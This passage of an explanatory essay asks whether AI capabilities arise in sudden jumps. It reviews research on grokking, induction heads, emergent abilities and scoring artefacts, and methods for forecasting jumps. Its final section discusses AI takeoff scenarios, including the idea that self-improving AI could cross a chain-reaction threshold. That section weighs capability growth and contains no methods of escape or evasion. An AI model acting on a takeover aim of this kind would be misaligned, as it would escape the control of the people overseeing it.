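dp/dt = q(s − pq) and dq/dt = p(s − pq)

The speed of each weight depends on the size of the other, so if both are close to zero, both barely move. If they start equal, they stay equal, and a = p². The rate of change of a is then 2p × dp/dt, or

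da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the logistic equation that described a mutant spreading through a population, with a/s in place of the mutants' share. At first a grows by a nearly constant percentage, but a percentage of almost nothing is still almost nothing. Later it levels off as it approaches s. If it starts at a₀, it reaches half its final value at time

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

The three patterns in the table all start at a = 0.001. One unit of time is 1,000 steps if the learning rate is 0.001.

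| Strength of pattern | Time to reach half its final value | Time to rise from 10 to 90 per cent | Share of the initial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 89% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 1% |

The network learns the patterns one after another, strongest first, so the loss falls in steps. The last step is too small to see easily on an ordinary chart. Starting a thousand times closer to zero would delay the three halfway points to about 2.5, 6.9 and 21, but each rise would take as long as before, so the steps would look sharper. With only one layer, the equation would be da/dt = s − a. All three patterns would then reach half their final value at about t = 0.7, and the loss would not fall in steps.

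The point where p and q are both zero is a saddle point, like those that may delay evolving populations. The loss falls if both weights increase together but rises if one increases while the other decreases. After learning the strongest pattern, the network is close to another saddle point, where it has fully learned that pattern but almost nothing of the others. Researchers call this sequence "saddle-to-saddle dynamics". Saxe and colleagues point out that linear networks have no local minimum worse than the best solution, so saddle points slow these networks but do not trap them.

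This derivation assumes that the patterns don't interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues found that it was a good approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights, and for one nonlinear network, though they warned that the nonlinear result probably depended on the task. Real training also calculates each gradient from a random sample of examples, which makes the steps noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this noise does not fundamentally change the staircase. But according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody had yet proved that deeper networks go from saddle to saddle throughout training. So although the staircase is a proven mechanism in simple networks, it is only a plausible one in large language models.

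### Grokking

A network can also memorise its examples long before it learns the rule behind them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on division "modulo 97". In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around after 96, much as hours do after 12. The network had about 400,000 weights and trained on half of the possible equations. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not tell from the input that 5 comes after 4.

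In under 1,000 steps, the network could answer almost all the training equations. It showed very little ability to answer equations it had not been trained on until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this delayed success "grokking". The delay is more striking than the speed of the improvement, which seems to have taken most of the million steps and would look sudden mainly on a logarithmic scale.

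The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, when the network saw about 25 to 30 per cent of the equations, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With much more data, the network improved on the training equations and the unseen ones at nearly the same time.

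Grokking depends on particular conditions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also found it outside neural networks, in simpler statistical methods including linear regression. They suggested that it could occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

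### Hidden progress before the jump

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) explains what happens inside a network during the wait. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The trained network represented each number as an angle on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and added numbers by adding their angles. With a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network combined the scores from five circles with different spacings, which gave the right answer clearly the highest total.

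Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could look for it in earlier copies of the network. They removed everything except the five circles and measured how well the network still performed. They also removed only the circles to see how much the network still relied on memory. These two measurements are "progress measures", quantities that change fairly smoothly while an ability forms, before it shows in performance. With them, the researchers found three phases of training, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data.

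| Epochs | Inside the network | Performance on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circular algorithm forms and gradually takes over from memory | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Improves suddenly |

Most of the algorithm had therefore formed before the visible jump. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The circular algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never grokked this task without weight decay or a similar rule. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so it can't be the only possible cause.

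Gradual progress can also be hidden in tasks where a partly correct answer gets no credit. In a parity task, the network receives a string of ones and zeros and has to determine whether a few secret positions contain an odd number of ones. Identifying all but one of those positions gives no better accuracy than guessing. If three of 50 positions are secret, there are 19,600 possible combinations, so gradual learning can look like a random search that suddenly succeeds.

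*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks made progress during the long wait before they suddenly learned parities. The gradient contained a slight signal from the secret positions, and training steadily amplified it, but this progress did not show in the loss or the error rate. Even with this signal, the number of training steps needed grew very quickly with the number of secret positions.

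### Induction heads in language models

The best-known jump in the training of language models involves a simple kind of copying. If a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, "Dursley" is a good guess for what comes next. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Components called attention heads move information from one token to another. To make this guess, a model needs two heads in different layers. The first head records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, called an induction head, uses this record to find which token followed the current one when it last appeared, and makes the model more likely to predict that token again.

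Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text. That is perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training for the large models.

The models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, which rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that a model typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th token, up from less than 1.2 times. The change made some predictions worse. When "Mrs Potter" first appeared in a passage from *Harry Potter*, the models now wrongly predicted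 "Dursley" after "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the design of the network so that a single layer could do the copying. One-layer models then learned to use context, which they hardly do otherwise, and models with more layers learned to do so earlier. Removing induction heads from small finished models took away most of their in-context learning. This is strong causal evidence for small models. For the largest models, the researchers had only about 15 saved copies per training run and did not try removing the heads, so the evidence is mostly that induction heads formed at about the same time as the improvement.

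### Do large language models keep learning in jumps?

The induction jump was large enough to make a small bump in the overall loss, which otherwise fell smoothly. Smaller jumps could be common but invisible, because the loss averages over so many predictions. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looked for them by grouping examples whose losses changed in similar ways during training, and found frequent breakthroughs in arithmetic and English that the average had hidden.

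Some language models also show delays that resemble grokking, even though they are mostly trained on each piece of text only once or a few times. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They separated pairs whose key phrase had appeared in a stretch of the training text from pairs whose key phrase had not. For five kinds of grammatical rule, the models succeeded on the second group only after a delay.

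Other researchers use artificial languages whose rules they fully know. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), a transformer first predicted the last word of a sentence from common three-word sequences. It next learned to distinguish real grammatical units from sequences that happened to look like them, and then learned deeper levels of the grammar in stages.

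These studies make it likely that large language models learn at least some skills in jumps, but they don't show that grokking itself is common in these models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that grokking experiments use much smaller datasets, many more passes through the data and different amounts of weight decay than the training of large language models. No study has shown that the numerical results of grokking experiments carry over to large models.

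A skill can improve suddenly even when the components behind it develop gradually. Barez and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced a sharp change.

### A trade-off between accuracy and simplicity

Singular learning theory offers a more general explanation of why learning might come in stages. It describes an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the weights and gives each one a probability. After n examples, this learner favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of approximately

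nL + λ ln n

Here L is the solution's average loss and λ is its "local learning coefficient", a measure of complexity. A solution with a high λ works only if many aspects of the weights are set precisely, which means few nearby settings do equally well.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and a λ of 5, while a complex one has a loss of 0.25 and a λ of 20. The learner's preference switches from the simple solution to the complex one at about 2,300 examples, even though the number of examples grows steadily. Similarly, when researchers compare models of fossil change, a more complicated model has to improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters.

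*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to programs that learn by acting, and tested it on one that had to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the trials and in a random position in the rest. The program first learned to move up and left at random, then to head for the top-left region and pick up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, its performance improved sharply while its estimated complexity rose.

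Ordinary gradient descent does not consider every setting of the weights, and Elliott and colleagues describe its connection to the theory as conjectural. The evidence so far is that different measurements match well. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports that most of the stages identified from changes in the coefficient coincided with changes in a transformer's structure and behaviour. Others have since applied such methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), but they had no independently identified mechanism to check the results against.

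### Waiting for a first success in reinforcement learning

Some jumps in training depend on luck. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the model has nothing to learn from.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. The model had to write programs for a puzzle in an unfamiliar programming language. At first it solved none of the problems, even with 128 attempts at each, and training with a pass-or-fail score did not improve its results.

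The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, although fewer than 1 per cent of the programs were fully correct. After they switched back to the pass-or-fail score, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

This resembles waiting for a rare mutation much more than the staircase does. Each training step included 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 in all. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, a success would come about every 13 steps, but if only one in 10 million did, it would take about 13,000. Partial credit probably helped by making full success common enough to find. Each success then made others more likely, which would explain why progress was so fast once it began.

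### Can researchers predict a jump?

Nanda and colleagues could define their progress measures for grokking only after they knew the algorithm the network ended up learning, and they said they could not predict when the jump would happen. Barez and colleagues find the same reliance on hindsight in nearly all the evidence for early-warning signs. Researchers usually identify a sign after training and then show that it was present earlier, which does not test whether it would have given a reliable warning.

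In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) ran a stricter test by training 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The ability to repeat earlier sequences, which depends on induction heads, appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, the head that records the previous token had formed first, typically 975 steps earlier. A forecast from the overall loss typically gave only 50 steps' warning.

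Howe then fixed a rule that predicted a 300-step window for the jump, and tested it on new runs. The jump fell within the predicted window in all ten runs with a wider network and in nine of ten with a different artificial language. The rule was usually within 150 steps, while always guessing the middle of the original range could be wrong by up to 875.

The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which recording the previous token was useful in itself. In ten runs where induction heads could not form, the rule predicted them every time. Combining the warning sign with an early improvement in copying removed these false alarms. The 975-step gap between the warning sign and the jump more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate. Predicting that the jump would come at about 1.19 times the time of the warning sign worked better than assuming a fixed gap.

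In saved copies of three families of public language models, the previous-token head also formed before the copying ability. In one family, OLMo-2, the head was present after a billion tokens, while the ability was still absent. But public setups usually have only one training run each, so Howe could not use them to test the timing of individual forecasts. The method also works only if researchers already know which component has to form first.

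The warning sign might also appear suddenly. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed a simplified network that learns to copy the previous token, the component Howe used as a sign. With standard attention, the network's loss dropped abruptly once the training set passed about 300 sequences. With a simpler "linear" kind, the copying pattern developed gradually. Lavie and colleagues varied the amount of training data, whereas Howe followed networks through time, so their results don't conflict. Together they suggest that knowing the intermediate steps can help predict a jump, but that those steps may also appear abruptly.

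### How this compares with evolution

Saddle points are the closest parallel between training and evolution. Both a network and a population can be slow to improve even though a better solution is within reach. But the population needs a rare mutation to get there, while the network is already moving slowly in the right direction.

In both neural network training and evolution, hidden changes can also make a later, sudden one possible. The circular algorithm formed while the network still performed poorly on unseen sums, and one of Lenski's bacterial populations became more likely to evolve citrate use long before it did so. Neither gradient descent nor natural selection is guided by future benefits, but gradient descent can directly strengthen part of an ability when that part reduces the loss even slightly.

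Training differs from evolution mainly in that gradient descent calculates how to change every weight at once to lower the loss, while mutations arise whether or not they help and selection then sorts them. This matters most in tasks where partial solutions get no credit, such as parity and the strings of digits that Crutchfield and van Nimwegen used to simulate evolution. Their simulated population had to vary at random until it found a correct block, whereas the network learning parity could follow a faint gradient that did not show in its score.

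Because a gradient gives training a direction, the timing of jumps should also be more regular. In Howe's 30 runs, the slowest run took only 1.3 times as long to reach its jump as the fastest. If each run had been waiting for a single lucky event with a constant chance per step, the longest of 30 waits would typically be more than 100 times the shortest. Barez and colleagues report that language models also tend to acquire abilities at similar stages in different runs, with some exceptions. The timing should be less regular in reinforcement learning with rare successes, which depends partly on chance discoveries.

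These jumps are punctuated evolution rather than punctuated equilibrium, and other abilities of the same network may improve smoothly at the same time.

### Jumps in one run and jumps between models

A jump within one training run does not by itself imply a jump between generations of models. People normally use and benchmark a model only after its training has finished. Suppose two successive models both develop induction heads after about 4 billion tokens and then train on trillions more. Each improved suddenly early in training, but both finished models have the resulting ability, so the newer one shows no jump over the older one. Olsson and colleagues found that the final score for in-context learning was about the same across many of the model sizes they studied.

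A sudden jump in a skill during training would appear as a jump between model generations only if the older model's training ended before the jump and the newer model's training continued past it. Even then, the jump would stand out only in a test of that skill, unless many skills jumped together.

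## Abilities that appear suddenly as AI models grow

Researchers can also look for jumps by comparing finished models of different sizes. Average error falls smoothly as language models get larger, but scores on some tasks stay near zero, or no better than guessing, over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply. People disagree about whether such a rise comes from a change in the models or from how researchers score the task. This matters for forecasting because, if the scoring creates the rise, another measure of performance may improve steadily enough to predict it.

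### Smooth scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Researchers estimate E, a, b, α and β from models they have already trained.

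The exponents for language models are small. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that the loss of six models from the public Pythia family fell with model size N roughly as N^−0.083, although a seventh, larger model did not fit the trend. At that rate, a model ten times as large has a loss about 17 per cent lower.

### Sharp rises on particular tasks

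*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. It calls these abilities emergent, and extending a smooth curve from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted them. On a typical chart, scores stay close to random guessing until the models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance.

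| Ability | Model family | Size at which it appeared (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 30 of those subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| Answering truthfully when a question invites a common error | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging the meaning of a word in context | PaLM | 540 billion |

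Wei and colleagues point out that better data or training can make an ability appear in a smaller model, so these sizes are not fixed thresholds.

When models are too small for a task, their repeated failures can look like a limit of the method. This happened with the word-meaning task. After GPT-3 did no better than guessing, its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame and recommended trying another. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about ten times as much training computation.

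Wei and colleagues also found evidence that these abilities may develop less suddenly than they appear to. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores had not changed. The models were getting closer to the right answer, but the scoring did not count this progress.

### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed this observation into a general objection. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

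p^L

For an answer of 50 tokens, small gains in p eventually make an enormous difference.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then shoots up. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.5 per cent chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about 60 per cent of the time, and so seem to lack the ability altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but they found that the formula matched the general shape of the published curves.

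They then tested the objection by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only completely correct answers counted, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. When the researchers rescored the same answers by the number of tokens that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under the all-or-nothing rule. The largest model also had 26 times as many weights as the next largest, so a gradual rise between them could have looked abrupt on a chart.

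The objection seems to apply well beyond arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues examined claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92 per cent involved one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the option the model rates most probable in a multiple-choice question is right. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used these rules overall. In a more direct test, the sharp rises in the scores of Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model gives to the options are from the right answer.

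Schaeffer and colleagues did not conclude that emergent abilities are impossible, only that some of the reported ones were products of the scoring.

### Replies to the objection

Smoother scoring does not change what a user receives. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. If accuracy per token rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance of getting a correct 50-token program rises from about 1 in 200 to about 3 in 5. That could turn a useless tool into one that people pay for, even if the jump was predictable.

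Some sharp rises also remain when researchers change the scoring method. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores rose as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four, exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The exam results showed the same threshold when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option instead of counting right answers.

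This is good evidence that smooth scoring does not always produce a smooth curve, but weaker evidence for jumps. Scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curves have a bend rather than a step. The Brier score also improved before the threshold, although Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the models were getting better at the task. And a loss of 2.2 has no special meaning for models trained on other text.

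Small networks also cannot do some tasks at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, a 2024 paper, describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Scoring the task differently could not remove that limit. But the task is artificial, and we can't infer from it how many of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list also require a minimum number of layers.

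### How many sharp steps make a smooth curve

Loss could fall smoothly even as abilities appear suddenly if a model learns many separate skills, each all at once. Michaud and colleagues proposed a quantization model with three assumptions. A language model either has a skill or lacks it. It learns skills in order of how often they help predict text. These frequencies follow a power law, so a few skills are useful very often and many are useful only rarely.

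A short sum shows how this works. Suppose half of all predictions depend on the most common skill, 1/6 on the next, then 1/12, then 1/20, so that the share for skill k is 1/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to 1. If a prediction has a loss of 1 when the model lacks the skill and 0 when it has it, the average loss falls as follows:

- after one skill, 1 − 1/2 = 1/2
- after two, 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3
- after three, 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4
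- after n, 1/(n + 1)

A model with ten times as many skills therefore has about a tenth of the loss, so the loss follows a power law even though each skill arrived in a single step. The first step halves the loss and would be obvious on a chart, but the hundredth lowers it by only 1 per cent. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the loss also follows a power law in the size of the network. More generally, if the frequency of skill k falls as k^−(α + 1), the loss remaining after n skills are learned falls as n^−α. With an exponent as low as 0.083, rare skills would together account for most of the loss.

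Michaud and colleagues first checked that real networks can behave this way. They trained small networks on 500 parity tasks, each with its own three secret positions, and made some tasks much more common than others. The error on each task fell sharply once the network or the training set was large enough, generally on the common tasks first, while the average error across tasks followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had designed the data to suit it.

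The evidence from language is much weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions rely on several skills, which is plausible but would let the theory fit almost any curve. They also used software to group 10,000 tokens by the skill that a small model seemed to be using. If the theory is right, group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, give or take at least 0.2. That range includes 1.08, but it is so wide that a tenfold increase in model size could reduce the loss by anything from 9 to 64 per cent.

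According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with the number of training steps. One likely weakness is that it treats skills as independent, when many probably build on others.

If the quantization model is broadly right, an ability that needs one skill, or several that are about equally common, should appear suddenly, while one that needs both common and rare skills should improve gradually. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help a model predict its training text. But for most abilities that people care about, nobody yet knows which skills are needed.

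### Different runs of the same model

Most charts of emergent abilities show a single training run at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer 200 times at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed. They taught the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks did well, others did badly and few fell in between.

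As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose that share is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one network at each size has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing the two smallest fail and the two largest succeed. The chart would seem to show a threshold, even though the chance of success rose by 20 percentage points at every step.

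Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure based on the loss, so the scoring had not created them. One change was abrupt. No copy succeeded below a minimum network size, but a few did very well as soon as the networks reached it, long before success became the usual result.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers replaced the last part of Qwen2.5, a family of public language models, with random weights and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the text, copies of the model with 500 million weights again fell into two groups. Some never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at least as well as guessing. All copies of a model three times as large scored about as well as guessing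 or better. This suggests that part of the sudden rise on MMLU, the exam benchmark in Wei and colleagues' list, comes from learning how to answer rather than from learning the subjects.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that luck plays a similar role in models trained from scratch. They compared ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all 20 models at the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared abruptly in each successful run, and on average it appeared earlier in larger models. The researchers also took attention patterns from a model just after the ability appeared and inserted them into a copy saved just before. This gave the earlier copy most of the ability, so those patterns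 were probably what it had lacked.

These results favour a position between the two sides. An individual model can acquire an ability suddenly, and better scoring does not always remove the jump. But as models grow, the likelihood and timing of the jump mostly change fairly smoothly. The main doubt is whether this also holds for the largest models, which are thousands of times bigger and which nobody trains repeatedly to check.

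### Predicting task scores from smaller models

Larger models' scores are often hard to forecast because many do not follow smooth trends. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Among the other 28, some scores got worse, some rose and then fell, and some were too noisy to show a trend, so not all of these tasks were sudden breakthroughs. The trend for the same task could also differ between two studies because of details such as the number of answer options.

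Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful. They trained models with up to 17 billion weights and predicted accuracy, Q, directly from training computation, C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

This formula can produce an apparently sudden rise in accuracy. If multiplying C by ten halves the right-hand side, successive tenfold increases raise accuracy from 1 per cent to 10, 32, 56 and 75 per cent. The formula was fitted to the smaller training runs and then predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest, on a set of mathematical word problems, was 5.6 points.

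Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The formula therefore works well once models have begun to show an ability, but it is much less useful for predicting when an ability that no model yet has will appear.

One way around this is to measure progress that the score misses. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each successive token. A model that can't solve the problem alone may still assign high probability to the expert's crucial steps. The researchers used these measurements during training to forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in computation, with about half the error of existing methods. The measurements also predicted how 18 finished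 models would rank on difficult reasoning tests, with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the models' loss on ordinary web text.

Poor experiments can also hide a trend. Lourie and colleagues found in 2026 that very small models are unusually sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256, even though their smallest models had only 4 million weights. Some apparent irregularity in small models may therefore come from poor tuning, though this study concerned loss rather than task scores.

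The recent work makes it hard to argue that task performance is generally unpredictable, but it gives little support to the view that the right metric will make every ability predictable well in advance.

### Do reasoning models still show emergence?

Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before answering, and developers usually train them with reinforcement learning. The arithmetic behind the metric objection applies to them too, with steps in place of tokens. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on a problem is roughly p^x, where p is its accuracy on a single step and x is the number of steps. On a 20-step problem, raising p from 80 to 95 per cent raises the chance of success from about 1 to 36 per cent. A model can therefore begin to solve problems it had always failed, even if it has learned no new kind of step.

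Extra reasoning can have a similar effect without further training. According to the mathematical model in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), longer reasoning lets smaller AI models solve tasks that would otherwise need larger ones. If so, model size alone is a poor guide to when an ability will appear.

But improvement at single steps does not explain every jump. Sun and colleagues' model suddenly learned to solve programming puzzles after a long plateau. They saw the same pattern in a different model with 14 billion weights and in a task that involved simulating bouncing balls. They argue that models can learn new procedures through reinforcement learning as well as improve old ones.

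Researchers have also found smooth laws for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved, plotted against the logarithm of computing power. Progress is slow at first, then fast, and then levels off. A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), found that this curve and a straight line both fitted the data closely. Forecasts from both were reliable for up to twice the computing power in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

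A twofold range is short, and the S-shaped fits usually leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time because including them makes the curve less stable. If a model has yet to succeed at a task even once, as was the case with Sun and colleagues' model, the curve has no rising part to fit. Abilities therefore still appear suddenly in reasoning models, and these formulas are least useful for tasks that a model has always failed so far.

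## Whether AI as a whole should be expected to advance in jumps

A jump in one network, or on one test, does not settle whether AI as a whole will advance in jumps. People who expect that it will often appeal to evolution, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution and neural network training are both searches for better designs.
2. Searches of this kind stall and then leap.
3. Therefore, AI progress need not be linear.

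The conclusion follows, but it is very weak, because it requires only that some searches sometimes jump, as Lenski's bacteria and the networks that learned parity did. Hardly anyone disputes it, since most people who expect smooth progress in AI expect it to be exponential rather than linear. People usually want the argument to support the stronger claim that AI will probably make a jump large enough to matter.

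Neither premise is strong enough to show that AI as a whole should be expected to advance in jumps. The first compares evolution with the training of one network, whereas AI as a whole advances because researchers try out many designs, data sources and training methods. A sudden change early in training, such as the formation of induction heads, can leave no jump between one finished model and the next. The second premise would have to be that such searches usually leap, and that they do so on the measure people care about. Lenski's populations moved in steps, yet their average fitness followed a smooth and predictable curve. The argument therefore shows that jumps are possible, but showing that they are likely would require a reason why many separate leaps won't average out. The argument's supporters have mostly relied on one example, the human species.

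### The rapid rise of human abilities

Humans and chimpanzees separated just a few million years ago and still share most of their DNA, but only humans have built cities and flown to the Moon. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a 2008 blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a steady search can produce a gap like this. Natural selection did not have to speed up, because one improvement made the next more valuable. Modelling other minds might have led to better self-modelling, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded whoever could outwit the rest. He called such a chain a "cascade". This particular chain was a guess, and he admitted to having a sample size of one.

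The post also describes a jump that comes from repeating a single process. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each split causes an average of k further splits, n rounds multiply the reaction by kⁿ. Over 10,000 rounds, the reaction shrinks to about a 400th of its original size if k is 0.9994, but grows to about 400 times that size if k is 1.0006, the value Fermi's reactor reached. Yudkowsky suggested that AI systems able to improve themselves might cross a similar threshold.

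Fermi's jump was predictable, however, because he had calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57. The nearest equivalent to k for AI is the returns to research, r, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses in a simple model. The model assumes that AI systems do all the research on their own software and that hardware stays fixed. If doubling the research effort eventually more than doubles the software's efficiency, r is above 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last, whereas progress slows down if r is below 1. The paper cites estimates by Erdil and colleagues that put r at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, and typically a little, but not statistically significantly, above 1 for other kinds of software. So nobody can yet say whether r is above or below 1 for AI research.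 The model also ignores the computing power that experiments need, so it overestimates growth.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply to the human example in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones.) He argued that chimpanzee evolution was "not primarily selecting for making and using technology" (quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*), so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could go unused for a very long time. Because AI developers do select for usefulness, they should find such changes early, and a weaker but still valuable system should arrive before a very powerful one.

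Christiano's "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards. It means that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

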